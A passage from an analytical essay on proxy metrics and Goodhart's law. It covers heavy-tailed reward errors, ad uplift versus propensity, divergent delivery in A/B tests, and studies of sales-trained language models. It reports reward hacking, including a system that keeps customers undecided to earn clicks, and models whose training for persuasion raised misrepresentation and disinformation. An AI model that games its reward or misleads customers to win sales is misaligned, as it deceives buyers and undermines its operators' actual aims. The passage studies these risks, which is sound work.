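The result depends on these conditions. If the omitted quality does not compete with the measured ones, raising the metric does not necessarily reduce it. If the omitted quality cannot fall far, the loss is limited, which is why banning the overstated pitch made purchases a good metric for the invented shop.

A metric can also pull a system away from the objective by rewarding a step on the way to it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward for such a step can lead to severe misalignment. For example, a system might earn 100 points for a sale, after which the customer stays away for 50 days, and 5 points for each day the customer spends clicking through products. Selling earns about 2 points a day, while keeping the customer undecided earns 5, so a system that plans far enough ahead will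 avoid making the sale.

### Rare errors and uneven errors

Even when the proxy leaves nothing out, a few huge errors can cause a reversal. Suppose again that the adverts' true values follow a standard normal distribution, and that sales records are accurate except for one advert in 1,000, where a tracking fault adds false sales. The false sales exceed any real difference between adverts, and they vary so widely that, when several adverts are faulty, the one with the most false sales wins.

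| Adverts tested | Chance that at least one is faulty | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | about 0 |

Testing 100 adverts works very well here, but testing 10,000 is no better than choosing at random.

The error in a proxy, meaning the gap between the proxy score and the true value, is *heavy-tailed* when extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, ever stricter selection by the proxy returns average true value to its starting level. If the error is independent and light-tailed, true value can keep rising without limit. The paper also shows that a penalty on KL divergence does not rule out the loss of true value, because a model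 can achieve a very high average proxy score by very rarely producing an output with an extreme score.

It is unclear how often this happens with language models. Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two open reward models and found them consistent with light tails. They therefore suspect that the fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments happened instead because the size of the error depends on the true value.

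In one example, the error is normal and averages zero at every level of true value V, but it occurs only when V is between −1 and 1, so scores outside that range are exact. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from options of middling value, because only they can have large errors, and the expected true value of the top-scoring option falls back to zero. The same could happen to a shop that chooses adverts by click count, even if the counts are accurate on average at every level of quality. If counts are very unpredictable for gimmicky, middling adverts but consistent for the best and worst ones, the shop could end up choosing a gimmicky advert.

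### The same budget with two different flaws

True value can fall without rising first. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes four ways it can change as optimisation pressure increases: it can improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or decline immediately. Wahi's small exact model shows how the outcome depends on where the proxy's errors are. In it, a system can produce five outputs, which two proxies score differently.

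| Output | How often the system produces it | True value | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two rare outputs. Proxy B overrates the most common one, which is worthless. Wahi's formula gives the average true value when the system generates n outputs and keeps the highest scorer:

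| Outputs generated | True value with proxy A | True value with proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.29 | practically 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | practically 0 |

With eight outputs, proxy A more than doubles the true value and proxy B eliminates nearly all of it. Limiting n therefore cannot guarantee safety by itself, and neither can limiting how far a system moves from its starting behaviour. In another of Wahi's examples, a policy with a KL divergence of 0.013 exploits the proxy more than one with a divergence of 0.280, because the smaller change goes directly towards the error.

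Proxy B's flaw would be easier to find, because anyone who checked a handful of ordinary outputs would notice that half of them were worthless but scored highly. Proxy A is accurate to within 0.10 on 96% of the system's ordinary outputs, so it could easily pass the same check and fail only under heavy optimisation.

### What a new audience does to the correlation

A change of audience can weaken a proxy even if the metric's errors stay the same size. For an error independent of true value, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the correlation between proxy and objective as

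ρ = 1 / √(1 + ε²), where ε² = Var(e) / Var(V).

Suppose the proxy's error has a standard deviation of 0.5. Among a shop's regular customers, the true values of different pitches have a standard deviation of 1, so the ratio of error to true-value spread is ε = 0.5, and the proxy's correlation with true value is ρ = 0.89. Among new visitors, the true values have a standard deviation of only 0.25, so ε = 2 and ρ = 0.45. If the distributions are normal, each extra point of proxy score corresponds to an average of 0.8 extra points of true value among regulars, but only 0.2 among new visitors.

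The sign can change too if the error depends on true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyse normal distributions with variance a for the true value, variance b for the error, and covariance c between them. The expected gain in true value per extra point of proxy score is

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c),

and the correlation is (a + c) / √(a(a + b + 2c)). A negative c means that the metric tends to overrate poor options, as purchases did with the overstated pitch among browsers. Here are two invented segments:

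| Segment | a | b | c | True value per point of proxy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed buyers | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Casual browsers | 1 | 4 | −1.5 | −0.25 | −0.35 |

Among these browsers, optimising the proxy does harm from the first step, with no initial rise.

Now suppose that everyone sees the same pitch, a share w of the audience are browsers, and a pitch's results in one segment reveal nothing about its results in the other. The covariance between proxy and true value across the whole audience is

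(1 − w)² × 1 − w² × 0.5.

The overall correlation is positive when browsers make up less than about 59% of the audience. It is 0.44 at 40% browsers and −0.29 at 80%. As with the invented shop, a campaign that brought in more browsers could make a useful metric harmful.

### When a proxy stays useful

Many proxies still work well under moderate optimisation pressure. When true values and errors are normally distributed, Majka and El-Mhamdi call the divergence "benign" if true values vary more than errors do. Among the very top scorers, the proxy becomes a poor guide to which option is best, but their average true value keeps rising. This holds whether the error is independent of true value or correlated with it. Even a proxy that has a correlation of 0.5 with true value captures half the available gain if both are normally distributed, which is far better than choosing at random.

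El-Mhamdi and Hoang roughly estimate how selective an owner can be. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the metric stays informative among the selected options as long as they make up more than about exp(−1/(2ε²)) of the total. If the errors follow a power law, a common heavy-tailed pattern, and true value has an upper limit, the metric can start to fail once the selected share falls to about ε.

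| Correlation between proxy and objective | Rough limit with normal errors | Rough limit with power-law errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | top 12% | top half |
| 0.99 | top one in 50 billion | top 14% |

If true value and error are both normal, stricter selection past the limit still raises average true value, although the metric is then little help in identifying the best of the selected options. With power-law errors, stricter selection can reduce true value. To select the top 1% safely in that case, an owner would need a correlation of about 0.99995 between the metric and true value, which few business metrics are likely to reach.

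An incomplete metric can also be safe for a while. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small gains in the proxy are real gains if the metric covers the attributes that currently matter most and the system does not sacrifice the others needlessly. They measure how much an attribute matters by the extra utility it brings per unit of the shared resource. In the recommender example, this value starts at 0.5 for the measured qualities and 0.07 for the omitted ones, so the narrow metric is the right one at first. The values become equal when all four attributes reach 5, which is where total utility peaks. The designers could not detect this point from the metric alone, so they would have to look at variety and well-being to know when to stop.

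If a firm compares five headlines in its usual style on its usual customers, and the error in the sales figures is mostly random, it can expect the winner to be better than average. A generator that writes thousands of headlines for a new audience has many more chances to produce one that scores well because of a fault in the metric. The metric's past accuracy is also much weaker evidence that it will work in this case.

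## Should a system target likely buyers or persuadable ones?

Advertisers commonly count every sale that follows an advert as a sale the advert caused. Some of the buyers would have bought anyway, so the count overstates the advert's effect, especially for the best customers. A system that maximises this count will target people who were already about to buy.

A person's *propensity* is the bare chance that they will buy. *Uplift* is the change in that chance that the advert causes:

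uplift = P(buy | shown the advert) − P(buy | not shown).

Suppose a shop can advertise to 1,000 loyal customers or 1,000 newcomers. Of the loyal customers, 10% would buy without the advert and 10.5% would buy with it. For newcomers, the figures are 1% and 3%. The shop earns $40 on each sale, and reaching either group costs $400.

| Group | Sales without the advert | Credited sales | Caused sales | Apparent profit | Actual profit |
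|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal customers | 100 | 105 | 5 | $3,800 | −$200 |
| Newcomers | 10 | 30 | 20 | $800 | $400 |

By credited sales, the shop should advertise to loyal customers, and it would lose money doing so. By uplift, it should advertise to newcomers.

An advert auction has the same flaw if it multiplies the bid by the chance that someone buys after seeing the advert. If a shop bids $5 per purchase, 1,000 impressions are worth $525 among loyal customers and $150 among newcomers. If the shop bid $5 only for purchases the advert caused, the same impressions would be worth $25 among loyal customers and $100 among newcomers. More accurate predictions would not help, because loyal customers really are more likely to buy after seeing the advert.

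The credited rate is the unprompted rate plus the uplift, and the unprompted rate usually varies far more between people. Suppose the unprompted rate has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across a shop's segments, while uplift has one of 0.5 points. If the two are uncorrelated, the correlation between the credited rate and uplift is only 0.10. If loyal customers are slightly harder to persuade, so that the unprompted rate's correlation with uplift is below −0.1, segments with higher credited rates tend to have less uplift.

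Platforms' crediting rules readily allow this. According to *Beyond Last Click*, a guide by the agency Logical Position, Meta by default credits an advert with a purchase if the buyer clicked it in the previous seven days or merely viewed it in the previous day.

### Withholding the advert

Nobody can both see an advert and not see it, so a firm can't observe one person's uplift. It can estimate average uplift by withholding the advert from a random group and comparing the two groups' averages. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's version, the Lift test. Four of the five researchers work for Meta.

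Meta assigns people at random to a test group or a control group, and its software selects viewers the same way in both. When the advert wins a slot for someone in the control group, Meta removes it just before display and shows the next-best advert instead. The test compares all purchases in the two groups, including those by people who never saw the advert. Including these purchases keeps the groups comparable but adds noise.

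Burtch and colleagues compared the test and control groups in 3,204 Lift tests on 86 user traits. They divided each gap between the groups' averages by the trait's standard deviation. Only 0.16% of the results exceeded 0.2, a common threshold for a meaningful difference, so the groups were very similar. However, a Lift test measures an advert's effect only on the audience that the software chose. If the software showed the shop's advert only to loyal customers, the test would correctly find that the advert caused five sales per 1,000 people, but it would not measure the effect on newcomers.

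The best-known field evidence comes from a series of large experiments on eBay's search adverts, reported in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015). In one, eBay stopped paying for adverts on searches for its own name on Yahoo and MSN but kept paying on Google. About 99.5% of the lost clicks came through the free search results instead. People who typed "eBay" were already trying to reach the site, and Blake and colleagues found no measurable short-term benefit from these adverts.

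For other keywords, eBay switched its adverts off in randomly chosen US regions. The adverts influenced new and infrequent customers, but most of the money went on frequent customers, whose purchases the adverts did not change, so the average return was negative. Estimates made without an experiment had been several times too high, because people who click on search adverts also intend to buy.

eBay's customers resemble the invented shop's, though eBay was an unusually famous brand. A little-known firm that stopped advertising on its own name might lose customers to rivals who bid on it.

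### Customers who are likely to leave

Subscription firms often predict which customers are most likely to leave, or *churn*, and send them an incentive to stay. Retention has the most room to improve among these customers, but they may already have decided to leave.

In *Retention Futility*, Ascarza (2018) examined this practice with two field experiments. A membership organisation in North America added a gift to some of its renewal messages, and a mobile phone company in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit for topping up. Ascarza used the results to model how customers with different histories responded and to estimate what each targeting rule would have achieved. According to the prize committee's statement in the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for "Retention Futility"*, targeting the most responsive customers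 instead of the riskiest reduced churn by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points. In some cases, targeting the riskiest customers increased churn.

An offer meant to keep customers can drive some of them away. *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* describes an experiment in which a company encouraged some customers to switch to the plan that would cost them least. Over the next three months, 10% of them left, compared with 6% of the control group. The campaign may have broken customers' habit of staying put and drawn their attention to their past usage. A firm that counted every customer who stayed after receiving a recommendation as a success would have calculated a 90% success rate for the campaign.

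Customers at high risk of leaving can sometimes be persuaded to stay. *Target the Ego or Target the Group* describes a telecommunications company that phoned a random selection of customers who were likely to leave, which reduced their churn by 1.9 percentage points from 17.2%. The result supports calling these customers over doing nothing, but it doesn't show whether the same calls would have kept more customers if made to a different group.

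Uplift also doesn't account for how much each customer is worth. A 4-point reduction in churn is worth $2 for a customer who brings in $50, while a 1-point reduction is worth $6 for one who brings in $600. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* therefore ranks customers by the profit an intervention adds after its cost, and this approach was significantly more profitable than competing models in two field experiments.

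### Reminders to students

The people most in need of help may also be the wrong target for a message. In *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023) studied text and email reminders that encouraged community college students in New York City to complete the annual renewal of their federal financial aid applications by a priority deadline of 30 June. The control group received only the college's usual emails.

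The 2017 trial included 25,167 students, half of whom received the reminders. The share who applied on time rose from 37% to 43%, an increase of 6.4 percentage points (standard error 0.6). A larger trial in 2018 found an increase of 12.1 points, but only about 14% of its students were in the control group, so Athey and colleagues used the 2017 data to compare targeting rules.

The researchers asked how much of the full benefit a college could keep if it sent reminders to only half the students. One method for choosing them was a *causal forest*, which divides students into groups with similar traits, compares reminded and unreminded students within each group, and averages the results over thousands of such divisions. Another was a simple formula based on each student's predicted chance of applying without a reminder.

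| Half of the students who get reminders | Share of the full benefit (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Those least likely to apply | under one third |
| A random half | one half |
| Highest uplift, by causal forest | 68% (60–77%) |
| Highest uplift, by simple formula | 75% (67–84%) |

Choosing the students who seemed to need a reminder most worked worse than choosing at random. Some of them had dropped out of college, and reminders had less effect on those students. Athey and colleagues suggest that a weak nudge works best on people who are already close to acting. Targeting the students most likely to apply performed well, and it beat the causal forest when the college could remind a large share of students.

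These figures are estimates from the original trial, not results of new trials with targeted reminders. Athey and colleagues tested each model only on students whose data it had not been trained on, which guards against overstating its performance.

Targeting the people most likely to act was a mistake for eBay's paid advertising but worked well for reminders to apply in New York. Targeting likely people and targeting persuadable ones both sound sensible in advance, and only an experiment could show which suited the message and the audience.

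### Why uplift is hard to learn, and when propensity will do

A firm can train a propensity model on ordinary sales records, which show whether each person bought. Those records don't show anyone's uplift. To estimate it, the firm must withhold the advert from enough people, and may lose some sales by doing so, then measure a small difference between two noisy purchase rates.

For the invented shop's loyal customers, chance typically moves the number of sales per 1,000 people by about 10, and the difference between two such groups by about 14. The five caused sales would be too few to distinguish from that variation. The shop would need about 45,000 loyal customers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, by the sample-size formula for A/B tests given earlier. About 600 newcomers in each group would be enough, because their uplift is four times as large and their purchases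 vary less.

Dividing an audience into finer segments makes the problem worse. Even with tens of thousands of students, the causal forest exaggerated the differences between them. When it predicted a 10-point gap in uplift between two groups, the true gap averaged 5.5 to 8 points, depending on the year and the method.

The simple formula did better because the college had much less to estimate. It needed only one number from the experiment, on top of an ordinary prediction of who will apply. That number is the amount by which a reminder multiplies a student's odds of applying, which the formula assumes is the same for everyone. If the multiplier is 1.3, a 5% chance of applying rises to 6.4%, a 50% chance to 56.5%, and a 90% chance to 92.1%, so the students in the middle gain most.

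If an advert multiplies everyone's odds of buying by the same amount, the likeliest buyers get the largest uplift when purchase rates are far below 50%, as most are. For example, multiplying the odds by 1.3 raises a 1% chance of buying by 0.3 percentage points and a 10% chance by 2.6 points. A shop could then rank people by propensity and get the same order as by uplift. This doesn't work for the invented shop, because its advert triples newcomers' odds of buying but raises loyal customers' odds by less than 6%.

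Targeting by propensity is also reasonable when the firm has little experimental data. In simulations based on the student trial, the simple formula did well when students' responses differed modestly, and halving the number of students increased its advantage over the causal forest. When Athey and colleagues tripled the differences in response, the causal forest performed best.

A shop choosing between *messages* for one fixed audience doesn't need to measure uplift. If two random groups of loyal customers see different adverts, each group contains about the same number of people who would have bought anyway. Those sales cancel when the shop compares the adverts, so the advert with more sales also has more uplift. This works only if the two adverts reach the same kinds of people.

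### When an A/B test changes the audience

In A/B tests on advertising platforms, the two adverts often reach different mixes of people, a problem known as *divergent delivery*. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, explain that a platform first assigns each person at random to be eligible for advert A or advert B. Its delivery software then chooses which eligible people will see the advert, selecting for people who suit it. The same selection produces delivery skew between men and women, but here it distorts a comparison between messages.

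In one of their examples, a landscaper wants to know whether to promote gardens as beautiful or as sustainable. If the sustainability advert goes mainly to nature lovers and gets more enquiries, its message may be better, or nature lovers may be keener on this landscaper whatever the advert contains.

The test can even favour an advert that is worse for everyone. Braun and Schwartz illustrate this with two invented types of user, "Poets" and "Quants", and two adverts, one that uses words and one that uses numbers. The table shows each advert's *lift* (its average uplift in a group) in arbitrary units.

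| Advert | Lift among Poets | Lift among Quants | Quants' share of its viewers | Lift in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 12 | 31 | 42% | 20 |
| Numbers | 8 | 29 | 74% | 24 |

The words advert does better with both types, but the numbers advert wins the test because it reaches more Quants, who respond well to either advert. If Quants made up 57% of each advert's viewers, the words advert would win by 23 to 20. The advertiser could not spot the error because the platform does not report results for these types.

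A control group for each advert gives a sound estimate of that advert's effect on the people who saw it, so the lifts of 20 and 24 could both be correct. But they still come from different audiences, so the gap between them is not the effect of the message.

Braun and Schwartz found divergent delivery in their own 2018 test of recruitment adverts for the City of Detroit, which reached 96,150 people. Women made up 52.2% of those who saw adverts for a domestic violence officer and 47.4% of those who saw adverts for a patrol officer. Gender is one of the few traits that platforms report, so the audiences may also have differed in ways the test couldn't detect. The test didn't measure how often real tests pick the wrong advert.

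Burtch and colleagues measured the imbalance in 181,890 A/B tests on Meta and found that 22% of the standardised gaps between audiences exceeded 0.2, compared with 0.16% in the Lift tests. Many of these advertisers had deliberately given their two campaigns different budgets or target audiences. When both campaigns had the same goal, audience, budget and bidding, the share was still 14.4% if the goal was conversions, but 5.1% if it was awareness. Stronger optimisation for purchases therefore made the comparison between messages less trustworthy.

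Burtch and colleagues defend the design because it measures how the message and the delivery software perform together, which is what an advertiser who will run the winning campaign on the same platform wants to know. Braun and Schwartz partly agree. In the American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025), they object to people presenting the results as if the experiment were balanced, not to the tests themselves.

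Another problem with the defence is that Meta's A/B tests count only credited conversions. Suppose the invented shop tests two adverts, and the software shows the first to loyal customers and the second to newcomers. The A/B test would count 105 sales for the first advert and 30 for the second, while Lift tests would measure 5 extra sales from the first and 20 from the second. Knowing how the message and the delivery software perform together is useful only if the measure excludes sales that would have happened anyway.

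Advertisers comparing messages can reduce the imbalance by optimising both adverts for reach, using identical budgets, bids, schedules and audiences, and choosing the placement by hand, as Burtch and colleagues recommend. They found only 20 past tests that met a similarly strict standard, with about one showing per person, and saw no clear sign of imbalance in them. They checked age, gender and the numerical profiles that Meta uses to rank adverts, which partly answers the concern about hidden traits, though outside advertisers can't see those profiles. An advert that wins under these settings may lose its lead once the advertiser switches back to optimising for conversions and the software chooses a different audience.

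### Platforms that optimise for caused sales

Meta now lets advertisers directly pursue sales that their adverts cause. Alimehmeti (2026), in *Mastering Meta incremental attribution*, says this option launched in 2025 and describes it as a model that estimates which conversions would not have happened without the adverts. Jon Loomer (2025) explains that advertisers can optimise for these "incremental" conversions as well as count them, and should expect fewer reported conversions. The clearest case of this is an advert shown to people who have already visited the shop, many of whom would have come back anyway.

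In principle, the option changes whom the system looks for. In the auction example, the value of 1,000 loyal customers would fall from $525 to $25. But the software acts on predicted uplift rather than on an experiment for each campaign, so it faces all the difficulties that Athey and colleagues met.

The quality of that prediction depends on where the data comes from. Seer Interactive's *We Tested Meta's New Incremental Attribution setting on $1M in Ad Spend* describes the setting as comparing people who saw the adverts with people who did not. If Meta withheld the adverts at random, the comparison can isolate their effect. If the delivery software instead chose who saw them, the people it did not choose were probably already less likely to buy, and the estimate would again include some sales the adverts did not cause.

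Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, examined the setting using $1.05 million of its clients' spending from April 2025. Comparing the two counts shows how many conversions the new one removes, but not whether it removes the right ones. I would treat the setting as promising but unproven, since most of the public commentary comes from agencies, consultants and software vendors.

A Lift test with two campaigns would be a better check. One campaign would optimise for ordinary conversions and the other for incremental ones, with the same advert and budget and a separate control group for each. Suppose the ordinary campaign was credited with 500 sales and caused 40, while the incremental campaign was credited with 200 and caused 80. The advertiser's usual report would show 2.5 times as many sales for the ordinary campaign, although the incremental campaign caused twice as many. Divergent delivery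 would not invalidate this test, because the choice of audience is what the advertiser wants to compare.

Even a perfect measure of the purchases a pitch causes would leave out what happens after the sale. With the casual browsers in the earlier example, the overstated pitch would still score higher despite the product returns, because the same people would have bought without a pitch whichever one the system used. A system that maximised uplift in purchases would use that pitch and seek out the people it persuades, including those who would not have bought if they had known what the product does.

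## Do language models trained for sales or approval start to mislead?

A language model trained to increase sales might learn to write overstated pitches like the invented shop's, even if nobody asks for them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether this happens in sales, elections and social media. The title is their term for competitive success that a model achieves by becoming less honest or safe. ICML, a major machine learning conference, lists the paper for 2026.

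### Training for simulated customers, voters and users

El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B from Alibaba and Llama-3.1-8B from Meta. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronics, campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing. El and Zou instructed the models to write persuasive text but stay faithful to the source.

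GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played an audience of 20 characters with short biographies, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two messages, wrote its thoughts and chose a product to buy, a candidate to vote for or a post to like. The characters saw only the messages, so they could not check claims against the source.

One training method, *rejection fine-tuning*, kept the message that most characters preferred and made the model more likely to write it, along with the reasoning that had led to it. The other, *text feedback*, also trained the model to predict what the characters thought. For each pair of messages, it minimised

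−log π(winner | source) − Σ log π(thoughts of character i | source, both messages),

where π is the probability that the model gives to a text and the sum covers all 20 characters. Rejection fine-tuning uses only the first term.

A larger model, GPT-4o, then ran five checks on the test messages. It flagged pitches for *misrepresentation* if they involved conduct that would probably count as unfair or deceptive under US consumer law. It flagged campaign statements and posts for *disinformation* if they contained numbers missing from the source. It also flagged campaign statements for *populism*, meaning charged phrases such as "take back", and posts for *unsafe encouragement*, such as glamorising dangerous stunts. The table shows how often each trained model beat its untrained version, and the share of messages flagged before and after training.

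| Task | Model and training | Win rate | Misrepresentation or disinformation | Populism or unsafe encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% → 1.43% | – |
| Sales | Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% | – |
| Sales | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% → 2.41% | – |
| Sales | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% | – |
| Elections | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.70% → 6.97% | 26.69% → 30.01% |
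| Elections | Qwen, text feedback | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% | 26.69% → 29.87% |
| Elections | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 54.2% | 5.08% → 6.41% | 23.02% → 24.45% |
| Elections | Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Social media | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 55.4% | 1.66% → 3.97% | 1.60% → 1.69% |
| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% | 1.60% → 1.86% |
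| Social media | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 52.8% | 7.78% → 6.64% | 0.98% → 1.24% |
| Social media | Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% | 0.98% → 1.37% |

El and Zou report gains as percentage points above a 50% win rate, which is a tie. Their "6.3% increase in sales" means that customers chose the trained model's pitch 56.3% of the time. Every customer had to choose one of the two pitches, so total sales could not rise.

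El and Zou's headline figures for sales and elections also combine different training runs. The 6.3-point gain in sales came from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, but the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing came from Llama with text feedback. In the run that produced the sales gain, misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. For elections, the 4.9-point gain came from Llama, while the rises of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism came from Qwen. For social media, the 7.5-point gain and the rises of 188.6% in disinformation and 16.3% in unsafe encouragement all came from Qwen with text feedback.

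The relative increases can look dramatic because most of the starting rates were low. The 14.0% rise in misrepresentation, for example, was from 2.28% to 2.60%, or from about 23 pitches in 1,024 to about 27. Both rates are averages of three checks by GPT-4o, which flagged 1.76%, 2.54% and 2.54% of the untrained Llama's pitches, and 2.73%, 2.54% and 2.54% of the trained model's. Most of the difference comes from one low reading for the untrained model, so the result is weak evidence that training made Llama's pitches more misleading.

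Chance is a much less likely explanation for the change in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49. But the same training reduced Llama's rate from 7.78% to 5.53%, or from about 80 posts to 57. Across five checks on each of the two models, nine of the ten results got worse, which is better evidence of a general tendency than the sales figures alone.

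Misleading claims probably explain little of the gain in win rates. Text feedback raised Llama's sales win rate by 5.9 points, while the share of flagged pitches rose by only 0.32 points. Even if each additional flagged pitch had gone from winning half its customers to winning all of them, the overall win rate would have risen by 0.16 points. By the same calculation, misleading claims could account for at most 1.6 of the 7.5 points gained by Qwen's social media posts. Unless GPT-4o missed many false claims, the models won mainly by writing more appealing text, and the false claims were a side effect.

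In El and Zou's example of a watch case, the untrained model's pitch did not mention the material. The pitch written after rejection fine-tuning praised "high-quality materials", and the one written after text feedback described soft, flexible silicone, although the product description never mentioned silicone.

GPT-4o's checks were rough. A number missing from the source may still be true, and a false claim without a number passes the disinformation check. El and Zou compared GPT-4o's labels with human ones on 20 messages per check. Agreement was good except for unsafe encouragement, where GPT-4o missed four of ten cases. But ten clean pitches are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of 1% or 2%, which could account for most of the flagged pitches.

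### Real readers and a different simulated audience

El and Zou also asked people to choose between pitches from the untrained Llama and pitches from the version trained on text feedback. The 38 participants made 925 choices across 49 products and preferred the trained version in 520, or 56.2%, close to its 55.9% win rate with simulated customers. The reported p-value of 0.00016 is probably too low, because it was calculated as if all the choices were independent, even though each person made about 24 of them.

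The human test provides little evidence about honesty. At a misrepresentation rate of 2.6%, only about one of the 49 trained pitches would have contained a flagged claim. The participants also did not buy anything, so they never found out whether a description was accurate.

El and Zou then repeated the training with a simulated audience that had demographic profiles (age, sex, education level, income and urban or rural home) instead of biographies. On average, misrepresentation still rose by 18.0% and populism by 19.3%, while election disinformation did not change and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7%. Social media disinformation rose by 9.2% on average, but only because one large increase in Qwen outweighed three decreases.

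Qwen's sales improved much more with the demographic audience than with the biographical one, yet its misrepresentation rose less. With the demographic audience, text feedback raised its win rate by 7.8 points, and misrepresentation went from 1.17% to 1.24%. With the biographical audience, the win rate rose by only 0.5 points, while misrepresentation went from 0.91% to 1.27%. El and Zou suggest that exaggerated marketing and populist language appeal to many kinds of people, while the wording that leads to other problems may appeal to people with particular worldviews or experiences, which the demographic profiles leave out.

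The repeat also indicates how noisy the measurements are. The untrained models had learned from neither audience, so their rates should have been similar in both sets of tests, but GPT-4o flagged populism in 23.02% of the untrained Llama's statements in one set and 20.87% in the other. This gap is larger than the increase after training with the biographical audience, so small changes in the table deserve little weight.

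### Field trials of sales agents

Real customers can check a product when it arrives, and some return it. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) report experiments at a large international online retailer. One involved 44,614 customers who asked a question before buying in September or October 2023. A random two thirds got an AI chatbot, and the rest got an automatic message that no customer service was available.

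Sales per customer were 16.3% higher with the chatbot (the standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 28%), and the share of customers who bought something was 21.7% higher. The retailer tracked returns for a year and found no significant change. The share of four- and five-star reviews rose by 4.5%, though the evidence for this is weak (p < 0.10).

The finding on returns is only mildly reassuring, because just 3,076 of these customers made a purchase. If about 5% of orders come back, a comparison of this size could easily miss an increase of one percentage point. Fang and colleagues note that some dissatisfied customers may not bother to return a product. The retailer did not share the chatbot's conversations, so the researchers could not check them for false claims. Two of the five researchers were consultants to the retailer, and another was an employee.

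The chatbot could have raised sales just by answering questions, since the other customers got no answer. In further experiments, it performed about as well as human staff, and the chatbot and staff together brought in 11.5% more sales than staff alone (p < 0.10). These trials compare kinds of customer service, so they do not show what happens when training rewards a chatbot for making sales.

Other experiments at the same retailer suggest that AI text can increase sales by informing people. Nearly half of the retailer's own products had little or no written description. Adding AI-written descriptions raised sales by 2.1% and reduced the return rate by 3.9%, which is what we would expect if customers better understood what they were buying. Across the experiments, less experienced customers tended to respond more. They may have had the most to gain from extra information, but they may also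 be less likely to spot a false claim.

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) is a closer test of training for sales. Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo, a sales agent based on the open model Qwen3-32B. The company first trained the model to imitate the seller's side of commercial conversations. It then trained the model on 190,000 pairs of replies from similar points in different conversations. In each pair, the model learned to prefer the reply followed by a sign of progress, such as a booking or a stated intention to buy, over the one after which the customer stalled or left.

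This reward resembles the one in El and Zou's experiment, but Javo also learned from 34,000 examples to offer only approved discounts, make only claims that the catalogue supported, and say it was an AI when asked.

From May to September 2026, 100 websites randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to Javo, a chatbot using OpenAI's GPT-5.2, or no chatbot. Twenty of the sites also assigned some visitors to human staff. On the 85 sites that took payments, revenue per visitor after refunds and cancellations was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no chatbot (95% confidence interval 5.1% to 14.9%).

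| Outcome | Javo | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Orders returned | 4.0% | 4.1% with no chatbot |
| Bookings cancelled | 11.9% | 12.2% with no chatbot |
| Complaints per 1,000 visitors | 0.18 | 0.20 with no chatbot |
| Replies with an unsupported claim | 0.15% | 0.56% with GPT-5.2 |
| Replies with false urgency, scarcity or popularity | 0.01% | 0.05% with GPT-5.2 |
| Unauthorised offers | 0 | 3 with GPT-5.2 |

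Human auditors checked a random sample of 2,000 conversations from each chatbot, without knowing which one each came from. Both chatbots used a filter that checked prices, discounts and policy statements before customers saw them. The filter may have kept both error rates low, but it does not explain why Javo made fewer unsupported claims than GPT-5.2.

Javo's training on limits probably helped. The company trained another version without those 34,000 examples, and it scored slightly higher than Javo in simulated sales (7.13 out of 10, compared with 7.01). But on a test of completing retail tasks within store policy, it scored 58%, compared with 73% for Javo and 65% for the original Qwen model. So training for sales without the examples of limits made the model worse at this test. The company did not try that version on real customers.

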